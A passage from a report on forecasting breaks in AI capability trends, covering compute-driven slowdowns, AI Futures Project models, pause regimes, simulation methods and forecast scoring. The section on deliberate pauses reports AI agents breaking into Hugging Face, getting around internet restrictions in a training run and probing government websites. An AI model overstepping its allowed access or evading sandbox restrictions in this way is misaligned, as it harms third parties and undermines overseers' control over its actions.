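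Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for uneven training. The lines flattened slightly at the top, and they do not regard the evidence as decisive.

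They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top is real, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

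The proportional rule assumes that only compute drives algorithmic progress, so it excludes the possibility that AI labour speeds up research. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption of steady growth is harder to defend. The time horizon's doubling time shortened in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates a single growth rate for training compute since 2020. Something other than training compute seems to have changed the pace, and could do so again.

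METR expects a milder effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it predicted that limits on compute would slow growth in the time horizon somewhat, but that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies 37% of their combined growth, so if compute growth halved and algorithmic growth stayed the same, combined growth would fall by only 19%. This suggests a break size between about 0.5 and 0.8, which would slow an index growing by 15 points a year to between 7.5 and 12 points a year.

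Efficiency gains can let the capacity to run AI grow faster than hardware for a time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Exhausted methods and faster research

In a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason is the cost of further scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developers reward success. Ord estimated in October 2025 that laboratories had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

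Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project made a related argument in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of training compute, and thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026, but his two-year window runs to the end of 2027.

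The case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR expected substantial automation once time horizons reached tens of hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Ramez Naam is unconvinced. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

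Automation can rise a lot while the pace of progress stays nearly flat. In Kwa's model, humans do only the tasks that AI cannot, so automating a fraction $f$ of the work multiplies the labour on each remaining task by $1/(1-f)$. Research output is multiplied by that factor raised to the power $\alpha$, the weight of labour relative to compute. The value of $\alpha$ is about 0.21 at the middle of Kwa's ranges and 0.67 in an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite. The table shows the initial speed-up in algorithmic progress for each value, assuming fixed computing power and no other diminishing returns.

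| Share of research automated | Speed-up with $\alpha$ = 0.21 | Speed-up with $\alpha$ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 22 |

The gain would be hard to see in any capability index at 26%, but at 90% the forecast depends on the choice of $\alpha$. If algorithms supply 63% of present growth, the index's growth would rise from 15 points a year to about 21 with one value of $\alpha$ and 50 with the other. Using 50 points instead of 30 in the four-cause example raises expected growth over three years from 46 points to 56.

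Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation of AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple economic model, so it depends heavily on people's opinions.

### The AI Futures Project's growth assumptions

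The AI Futures Model is one of the most detailed published forecasts, with 33 parameters by Kwa's count. Its developers say that data support only some of the values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model lets the time horizon grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project reasons that some AI system will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite at a finite date. In the simplest version of such growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the time the last one took. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, $n$ doublings take

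$$d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months. As $n$ grows without limit, the total approaches $d/(1-r)$.

| Fraction $r$, with $d$ = 4 months | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinite time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 40 months | 80 months | Never |
| 0.95 | 32 months | 51 months | 80 months |
| 0.90 | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |

The version published with *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, assigned a 40–45% probability to this kind of growth, with $r$ at 0.90. The December 2025 model applies the fraction to effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) instead of calendar time.

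Small changes in this parameter move the forecast by many years. METR found that changing it could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, switching to exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the developers raised the fraction to 0.99 and got a date of January 2040. Keeping the original fraction but setting the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave nearly the same date.

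A steepening curve changes growth gradually along a path fixed by the parameters, so it is not a break model. Kokotajlo asked whether to model new paradigms instead as a yearly chance of a change in slope. Eli Lifland, who also helped make the model, said of the earlier version that a chance of switching after each doubling would be better than deciding at the start whether to switch, but that he had lacked the time to build it.

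Each forecaster sets his own values. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

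Lifland puts the required time horizon at 125 years, and Kokotajlo puts it at one year. The difference is about seven doublings, which would take more than 31 months at 4.5 months each. But in the AI Futures Project's calculations, using Lifland's figure instead of Kokotajlo's delays the milestone by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The model assumes accelerating growth, so doublings come much faster by then, and most of this very large disagreement doesn't show in the dates.

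In its next update, the AI Futures Project gave that assumption less weight by adding two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Going from 2 to 20 requires $\log_2(19/1)$, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months. It would take 44 months starting from 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

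All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

The update also corrected double counting. The model had treated today's rate of progress as what people would achieve without AI, although AI was already helping, and then added AI's help again, so it predicted the milestone too early. Peter Johnson had raised a similar objection to the *AI 2027* version. *AI 2027* used the recent speed-up in METR's trend to support a curve that steepens by itself, although its assumption about AI-assisted research could already explain the speed-up.

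### Deliberate pauses

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

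A forecaster could not have estimated the probability of such a halt from the ECI or time horizon data up to July. The pauses did not themselves break the frontier trend, because two weeks of growth at 15 points a year is only 0.6 points and other companies could keep setting records. But they are evidence about the probability of a long halt across the industry, which forecasters have to estimate from judgments about companies, governments and accidents.

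A pause can also end, which makes it a good candidate for a recurring regime. If the industry has a 4% chance each year of entering a pause and a 50% chance each year of leaving one, pauses last two years on average and the industry spends about 7% of its time in them in the long run. In the four-cause example, a pause lasts to the end of the forecast, which overstates its effect if pauses are this short.

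Since its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes deliberate slowdowns. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Some members had assumed no deliberate slowdown, while the project's documents implied an adjustment for one. A forecast of what will actually happen must also account for possible slowdowns.

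Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in that update, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a deliberate slowdown would push it past that date. If slowdowns are equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, the unconditional probability is 0.85 × 60%, or 51%. If they happen only when the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived by then, the probability is 60% − 15%, or 45%. The second case deserves some weight, because OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that only capable agents could have caused.

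### The judges' record

Experts have given very different dates for similar events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

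Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model erred in the same direction. With his settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated inputs it predicts dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project erred the other way. In 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. The model's forecast for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder was December 2028, but Lifland had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. This is some evidence for adjusting a model's output by judgment, though he is grading his own adjustment and the milestone has not yet been reached.

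Judgments can also be unstable. In a reply to the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. He then looked at his numbers again and withdrew the comparison, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Because judgments have erred in both directions, forecasters have no simple way to correct them. The record supports wide ranges and gives little reason to trust any one judge's yearly probability of a break to within a factor of two.

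### Arbitrary numbers and hidden zeros

Critics of judged probabilities object that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing them, and that a simulation makes the choice look like a finding. They found a good example in the *AI 2027* model. Johnson changed its present time horizon from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, a factor of about a million, and the forecast hardly changed in the runs with faster-than-exponential growth. This is because, under the formula above, the time horizon becomes infinite within 40 months wherever it starts if $r$ is 0.90 and the first doubling takes 4 months. Lifland agreed that the model behaved unreasonably for very low starting values.

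A critic who writes as titotal found further problems. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that fixing the errors he and Johnson pointed out moved one median from August 2027 to November 2029. The group argues that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that using both is better than using vibes alone. The episode partly supports this, since critics could find the errors only because the group had published its assumptions.

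Leaving breaks out of a model is also a judgment, because it sets their probability at zero. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His model includes a slowdown in compute growth after 2029, on the same schedule in every run, but neither of these exceptions. If their combined chance were 5% a year, the chance of at least one occurring within ten years would be about 40%.

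This reply defeats the idea that a plain trend is neutral, but it does not show that a judged number is better than zero. The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), makes the comparison exact. If the true chance of a break is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is lower, and so better, than that of a forecast of zero whenever

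$$q < 2p$$

The four causes together gave a 58% chance of a break within three years. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this forecast is expected to beat the plain trend, which assigns breaks a zero chance, if the true chance is above 29%. If AI trends break about as often as the ECI's short record suggests, the true chance is near 60%, and the expected scores are 0.24 for the judged forecast and 0.60 for the plain trend. If they break only as often as hardware trends, the true chance is about 8%, and the expected scores are 0.32 for the judged forecast and 0.08 for the plain trend. A logarithmic score penalizes the plain trend more heavily, because a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty the first time a break occurs.

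## Turning a break model into a forecasting input

A break model gives the forecaster a hazard rate and a distribution of growth rates after a break. A simulation combines these with the current level and slope of the series to produce an input distribution.

### The simulation step by step

Call the present level of the index $y_0$ and suppose the forecast date is $H$ years away.

1. Draw the current slope $b$ from its range of uncertainty.
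2. Draw the hazard rate $\lambda$, using a distribution that comes from past breaks, from judgment or from both.
3. Draw the break date. Pick a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and set $\tau = -\ln(U)/\lambda$.
4. If $\tau$ is less than $H$, draw a new slope $b'$. Otherwise this run has no break.
5. Add up the growth. The index ends at $y_0 + b\tau + b'(H-\tau)$ if there is a break and at $y_0 + bH$ if there is none.
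6. Store the result and go back to step 1, usually 10,000 times.

If $\lambda$ is 0.15 and $U$ happens to be 0.9, for example, the break comes after 0.70 years.

The current slope and the hazard rate are fixed but unknown, so the simulation draws each of them once per run. If it drew a new slope every year, high and low draws would partly cancel, and the forecast would understate the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points a year, the error after three years would be 2.6 points instead of 4.5. Redrawing the hazard every year would raise the chance of a break. With the ECI posterior from the prior $a = b = 1$, the chance of a break within three years is 61% if the simulation draws the hazard once per run, 67% if it draws it every year, and 70% if it uses the average hazard throughout.

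Some draws belong inside the yearly loop. If the hazard depends on the age of the regime or on spending, the simulation needs a draw each year to determine whether a break occurs. In a year when the hazard is 0.15, the probability of a break is $1-e^{-0.15}$, or 13.9%. Random yearly shocks like those in Farmer and Lafond's model also need a new draw each year. But the simulation draws a new slope only when a break occurs and keeps it until the next one.

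The steps above allow at most one break per run. If new regimes have the same hazard of 0.15, the chance of two or more breaks is 8% over three years but 44% over ten. For long forecasts, the simulation should therefore return to step 3 after each break and continue from that date. Simulation also avoids the need to list every case. In the Treasury-bill forecast by Pesaran and colleagues, two breaks can fall within 60 months in 1,770 ways.

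### A forecast that can be checked by hand

Suppose we forecast the ECI over three years, starting from 167, its record in September 2026. It grows by 15 points a year unless a break occurs. Breaks arrive at a rate of 0.15 a year, with at most one per run, and change the slope to 5 or 25 points a year with equal probability.

Without a break, the index ends at 167 + 45 = 212. This happens in $e^{-0.45}$, or 64%, of runs. The other 36% split equally between slower and faster growth. A break at time $\tau$ lowers or raises the final value by $10(3-\tau)$ points, so the two directions cancel and the mean stays at 212.

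To find the 5th percentile, the forecaster needs the date before which 5% of all runs have slowed:

$$\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-0.15\,t}\right) = 0.05$$

This gives $t$ = 0.70 years. A run that slows at that date ends at 212 − 10 × 2.30, or 189. By symmetry, the 95th percentile is 235.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slope since 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year. A normal distribution with that width, centred on 15, has a standard deviation of 1.5. If there is no break and only the starting slope varies, this distribution gives a range of about 204 to 220 after three years. That range is 15 points wide, compared with 46 for the break alone.

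Adding slope uncertainty to the simulation leaves the 5th and 95th percentiles at 189 and 235 but widens the middle of the distribution. With break uncertainty alone, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both exactly 212, and adding slope uncertainty moves them to about 207 and 217. A forecaster who needs only a typical range could concentrate on the slope, but one planning for bad or extreme cases should spend more time on the break.

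### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one assumption. The mean and the last column leave out slope uncertainty, so a reader can check them with the formulas above.

| Assumption changed | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile, break alone | With slope uncertainty | Chance of ending below 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 212 | 189–235 | 189–235 | 12% |
| Hazard 0.026 a year (hardware average) | 212 | 212 only | 203–221 | 2% |
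| Hazard 0.05 | 212 | 203–221 | 200–224 | 4% |
| Hazard 0.25 (one ECI break in four years) | 212 | 186–238 | 186–238 | 18% |
| 20% of breaks are slowdowns | 215.5 | 201–238 | 200–238 | 5% |
| 80% of breaks are slowdowns | 208.5 | 186–223 | 186–224 | 19% |
| New slope 10 or 20 | 212 | 201–223 | 200–224 | 4% |
| New slope 0 or 30 | 212 | 178–246 | 177–247 | 14% |

The hazard affects the width of the range more than the odds of slowing do. Switching from the hardware hazard rate to the ECI's own widens the range from 18 points to 52. But changing the hazard does not move the mean when slowdowns and accelerations are equally likely and equally large. Changing the odds of slowing moves the mean by about 1.2 points for every 10 percentage points of probability.

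The assumed new slope affects the ends of the range most, because the distance from 212 grows in proportion to the size of the break. It is also the assumption that the data constrain least.

The percentiles can hide changes in risk. When the hazard rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the 5th percentile falls by only 3 points, but the chance of ending below 200 rises by half. At the hardware rate, the break alone leaves the 5th and 95th percentiles both at 212, because fewer than 5% of runs slow down and fewer than 5% speed up. A forecaster who looked only at the 90% range might conclude that it was safe to leave out such a break.

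### Where the index starts

The value of 167 is for a single model, GPT-6 Astra, on its release day. In Epoch AI's analysis of data up to 1 September, the trend for reasoning models was at 165.3 two days later. Starting from the trend instead of the record lowers every outcome by 1.7 points. The trend is usually the better starting point, because a new record tends to be above it partly by luck. Starting from the record makes sense if the forecaster believes that GPT-6 Astra began a faster trend, but then the slope or the break should also reflect that belief.

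### How much history to use for the slope

A forecaster can estimate the current slope from data since the last break or from the whole record. Data from before the break pull the estimate towards the old slope, which introduces a bias. On the other hand, more data reduce the effect of noise. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, write the expected squared forecast error as

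$$\sigma^2\,(1 + B + E)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise after the break, $B$ the squared bias and $E$ the error from estimating the parameters with limited data. Both are measured in units of $\sigma^2$. Starting the window earlier raises $B$ and, unless the old data were noisier, lowers $E$. The best window therefore includes more old data if the break was small, if noise increased at the break, or if few observations have arrived since.

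For the ECI, a forecaster could use the slope since the 2024 bend, which is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of about 1.5, or the slope of a straight line through all 17 frontier points, which is 10.9 points a year with a standard error of about 0.7. If the break was real and the true slope is 15.5, the expected squared error is about 2.3 for the first estimate and $4.6^2 + 0.7^2$, or about 22, for the second. The second would have the smaller expected squared error only if its bias were less than about 1.3 points a year.

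A weighted average can be more accurate than either estimate. If their errors were independent, the best weight on the whole-record slope would be about 10%, which gives a slope of 15.1 points a year. This is close to the 15 in the worked example, and the gain in accuracy over 15.5 is small. Using the whole-record slope alone would lower the no-break forecast from 212 to about 200.

In practice, forecasters don't know the exact date or size of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on 5,000 artificial series per experiment. Trying to calculate the best window usually gave slightly less accurate forecasts than using only the data after the estimated break, because the calculation relied on poor estimates of the break. When the break was small, averaging forecasts from many windows worked better than trying to date it. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the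 estimated date averaged 62, so the data treated as post-break included many observations from before the break.

Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) keep the older data but weight regimes differently, and their simulations also show smaller prediction errors. But adding old data gradually can increase the error. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated pairs of linked series with a known break date. In one experiment with ten observations after the break, adding five older ones produced the largest error, while adding 20 or more produced a smaller error than adding none. With 100 observations after the break, adding three older ones produced the smallest error.

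All these methods choose a slope for the present regime. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break comes in the period they forecast, and note that if one could, the forecaster would also need a distribution for the parameters after the break. For the ECI, a simulation can start at the recent slope of 15 points a year and use the pre-2024 slope of about 8 as evidence about how slowly the index might grow after the next break.

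### Counting an acceleration twice

Suppose a forecaster sees signs that AI is speeding up AI research and raises the starting slope from 15 to 18, but leaves the chance of a future acceleration unchanged. The mean forecast rises from 212 to 219. If the chance of acceleration already accounted for this speed-up, much of the increase is double counting.

The error is worse if the simulation expresses break sizes as ratios. An acceleration from 15 to 25 points a year is a ratio of 1.67. Applying that ratio to a starting slope of 18 gives 30 points a year, so the evidence for faster growth has raised both the starting slope and the slope after the break.

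One solution is to draw at random, once per run, whether the acceleration has already begun. If it has, the run starts with the higher slope, and the forecaster removes the acceleration from the possible causes of future breaks. If it has not, the run starts with a slope of 15, and the acceleration may come later. METR's finding that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before could support either case, but the forecaster should not use it to raise both the slope and the break probability in the same run. The AI Futures Project corrected a similar error when it separated AI's current help with research from the rate of progress people would achieve without it.

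The same check applies to slowdowns. A forecaster who has already lowered the current slope because reinforcement learning is becoming expensive should not count that cost increase again as a future break.

### Breaks with a common cause

Many forecasts model computing power and algorithms separately. A fall in investment could slow both, because laboratories would buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. A simulation that draws the two breaks independently will greatly understate the chance that both slow together.

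Suppose computing power contributes 6 points a year to the ECI and algorithms contribute 9. Each contribution has a 20% chance of halving at the start of a three-year forecast.

| Final ECI score | Outcome | Independent breaks | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Neither slows | 64% | 80% |
| 203 | Only computing power slows | 16% | 0% |
| 198.5 | Only algorithms slow | 16% | 0% |
| 189.5 | Both slow | 4% | 20% |

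The mean is 207.5 in both cases, so checking the average would not reveal the mistake. But the 5th percentile falls from 198.5 to 189.5 when the breaks share a cause.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The simulation can draw a shared cause first, then a separate cause for each input. If the shared cause has a 12% probability and each separate cause has a 9% probability, each input still slows in about 20% of runs, and both slow in about 13%.

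The correlation can also be negative. If developers respond to a chip shortage by investing more in algorithms, as METR expected them to do in part, slower growth in computing power would make faster growth in algorithms more likely. A single correlation for all breaks would miss this difference between a chip shortage and a fall in investment, so it is better to model the causes of the breaks.

The same problem arises when a forecast uses several measures of capability. If one new training method speeds up growth in both the ECI and the time horizon, the simulation should draw that event once and apply it to both.

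### Averages of exponential growth

Because the ECI is a linear scale, equal gains and losses cancel in the mean, but not after the forecaster converts the index to a quantity that grows exponentially. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the approximate rate when Epoch AI launched the index, 45 points correspond to nine doublings, or 512-fold growth.

In the worked example, with the break alone, median growth is 512-fold but mean growth is about 1,930-fold. The 18% of runs with an acceleration account for 82% of that mean, and the 7% that accelerate in the first year account for 65% of it. Raising the hazard to 0.25 increases the mean to about 2,750-fold and leaves the median unchanged.

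To estimate a typical outcome, the forecaster should take the median of the results or average them on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary mean is right when the question concerns an expected total, such as expected spending or electricity use. But a few runs with fast growth determine that mean, so the forecaster has to check whether growth could continue at that rate. Limits on power or money may rule out the highest values.

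Averaging doubling times is a related mistake. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 or 12 months, the average is 8 months. But those doubling times correspond to growth rates of 3 doublings and 1 doubling a year, which average to 2 a year, or one every 6 months. If the simulation covers a fixed length of time, the forecaster should average the growth rates.

### Forecasts that assume no pause

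The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown, while a break model may include pauses. Averaging the two sets of probabilities therefore combines forecasts made under different assumptions.

In an earlier example, a 60% chance of reaching a milestone without a deliberate slowdown became 51% once the forecaster allowed a 15% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. If another model gives an unconditional probability of 45%, the forecaster should average it with the 51%, not the 60%. It would also be a mistake to reduce the 45% for a possible slowdown, because an unconditional probability already includes that risk.

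Conditional forecasts from a simulation also need care, because the result depends on how the condition is applied. The four causes of a break in the earlier example had a combined probability of 25% a year, including 4% for a pause. If the forecaster runs that model and discards every run with a pause, the chance of some other break within three years is 54%. If the forecaster instead sets the chance of a pause to zero before the simulation starts, it is 51%.

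The difference arises because each run allows only one break. Once another cause has produced a break, a pause can no longer occur in that run, so discarding the runs with pauses leaves too large a share of runs with other breaks. To estimate what would happen if nobody paused AI development, the forecaster should remove pauses as a possible cause of breaks before running the simulation.

### What to report

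A single range of 189 to 235 doesn't tell the reader whether it comes from a poorly known slope or from possible breaks. The worked forecast is clearer in parts, with slope uncertainty included:

| Outcome | Probability | Central value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 64% | 212 (mean) | 204–220 |
| Break to slower growth | 18% | 196 (mean) | 183–211 |
| Break to faster growth | 18% | 228 (mean) | 213–241 |
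| All runs | 100% | 212 (mean and median) | 189–235 |

With this table, a reader who thinks breaks are half as likely can change the weights without rerunning the simulation. The result is only approximate, because the hazard also affects when breaks occur within the three years.

The forecaster should publish the forecast with a sensitivity table like the one above and the probabilities of the outcomes that matter for a decision, such as the 12% chance of ending below 200. The forecaster should also give the minimum size that counts as a break, and say whether the hazard comes from data or judgment and whether the forecast includes deliberate pauses.

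The forecast should also give the date of the index edition it uses. GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 in Epoch AI's December 2025 data to 153.3 in its September 2026 data, although the model had not changed. Epoch AI's move to a Bayesian method in November could shift scores again. Before the result is known, the forecaster should decide whether to keep recalculating the old index or to set a rule for converting between the old and new ones.

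### How to score the forecast

The simplest target is the index itself, because everyone can see its value on the forecast date. For a 90% range, one standard measure is the interval score:

$$\text{score} = \text{width} + 20 \times \text{distance outside the range}$$

Lower scores are better. The width term penalises a forecaster who makes the range very wide just to be safe. The table compares the range from the break model with the one from slope uncertainty alone.

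| ECI after three years | Break model (189–235) | No-break model (204.5–219.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 46 | 15 |
| 200 | 46 | 105 |
| 190 | 46 | 305 |
| 180 | 226 | 505 |

If breaks arrive exactly as the model assumes, the expected scores are about 53 for the break model and 83 for the no-break model, ignoring slope uncertainty in the outcomes. But the no-break model would score better in most three-year periods, because usually no break occurs. One good score for the no-break model would therefore be weak evidence against including breaks.

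Scores for the first few months are even less informative. Epoch AI has already published a no-break benchmark, a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.4 for the next record-setting reasoning model on 1 January 2027. The break model gives only a 5% chance of a break between 3 September 2026 and that date, and such a break could move the index by at most 3.3 points. Starting at the record instead of the trend changes every run by almost 2 points, so an early comparison would mostly test the starting level.

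Epoch AI's range also includes the scatter of individual models around the trend. A simulation that forecasts a record score should add this scatter to the final value before comparison with that range. A logarithmic scoring rule also requires the scatter because it uses the probability density at the outcome. With the break alone, 64% of the simulated runs land on exactly 212, where there is no ordinary density.

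Forecasters can also score the break probability with the Brier score, but they need a rule for deciding whether a break happened. The rule should fix the test, the minimum break size and the decision date in advance. Forecasters can estimate its false positive rate by applying it to simulated series without breaks. In the worked example, about one break in seven would still be hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty about the slope, because it falls in the last six months and moves the index by less than 5 points. The forecaster could wait another year before deciding, as Hamilton waits a further quarter before judging whether the US economy was in recession.

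Forecasts for several dates and series provide more evidence than a single forecast, as long as the scorer accounts for their overlap. If one event in 2027 speeds up growth in the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, all three forecasts may miss in the same direction, and together they count as only one test of the break probability.
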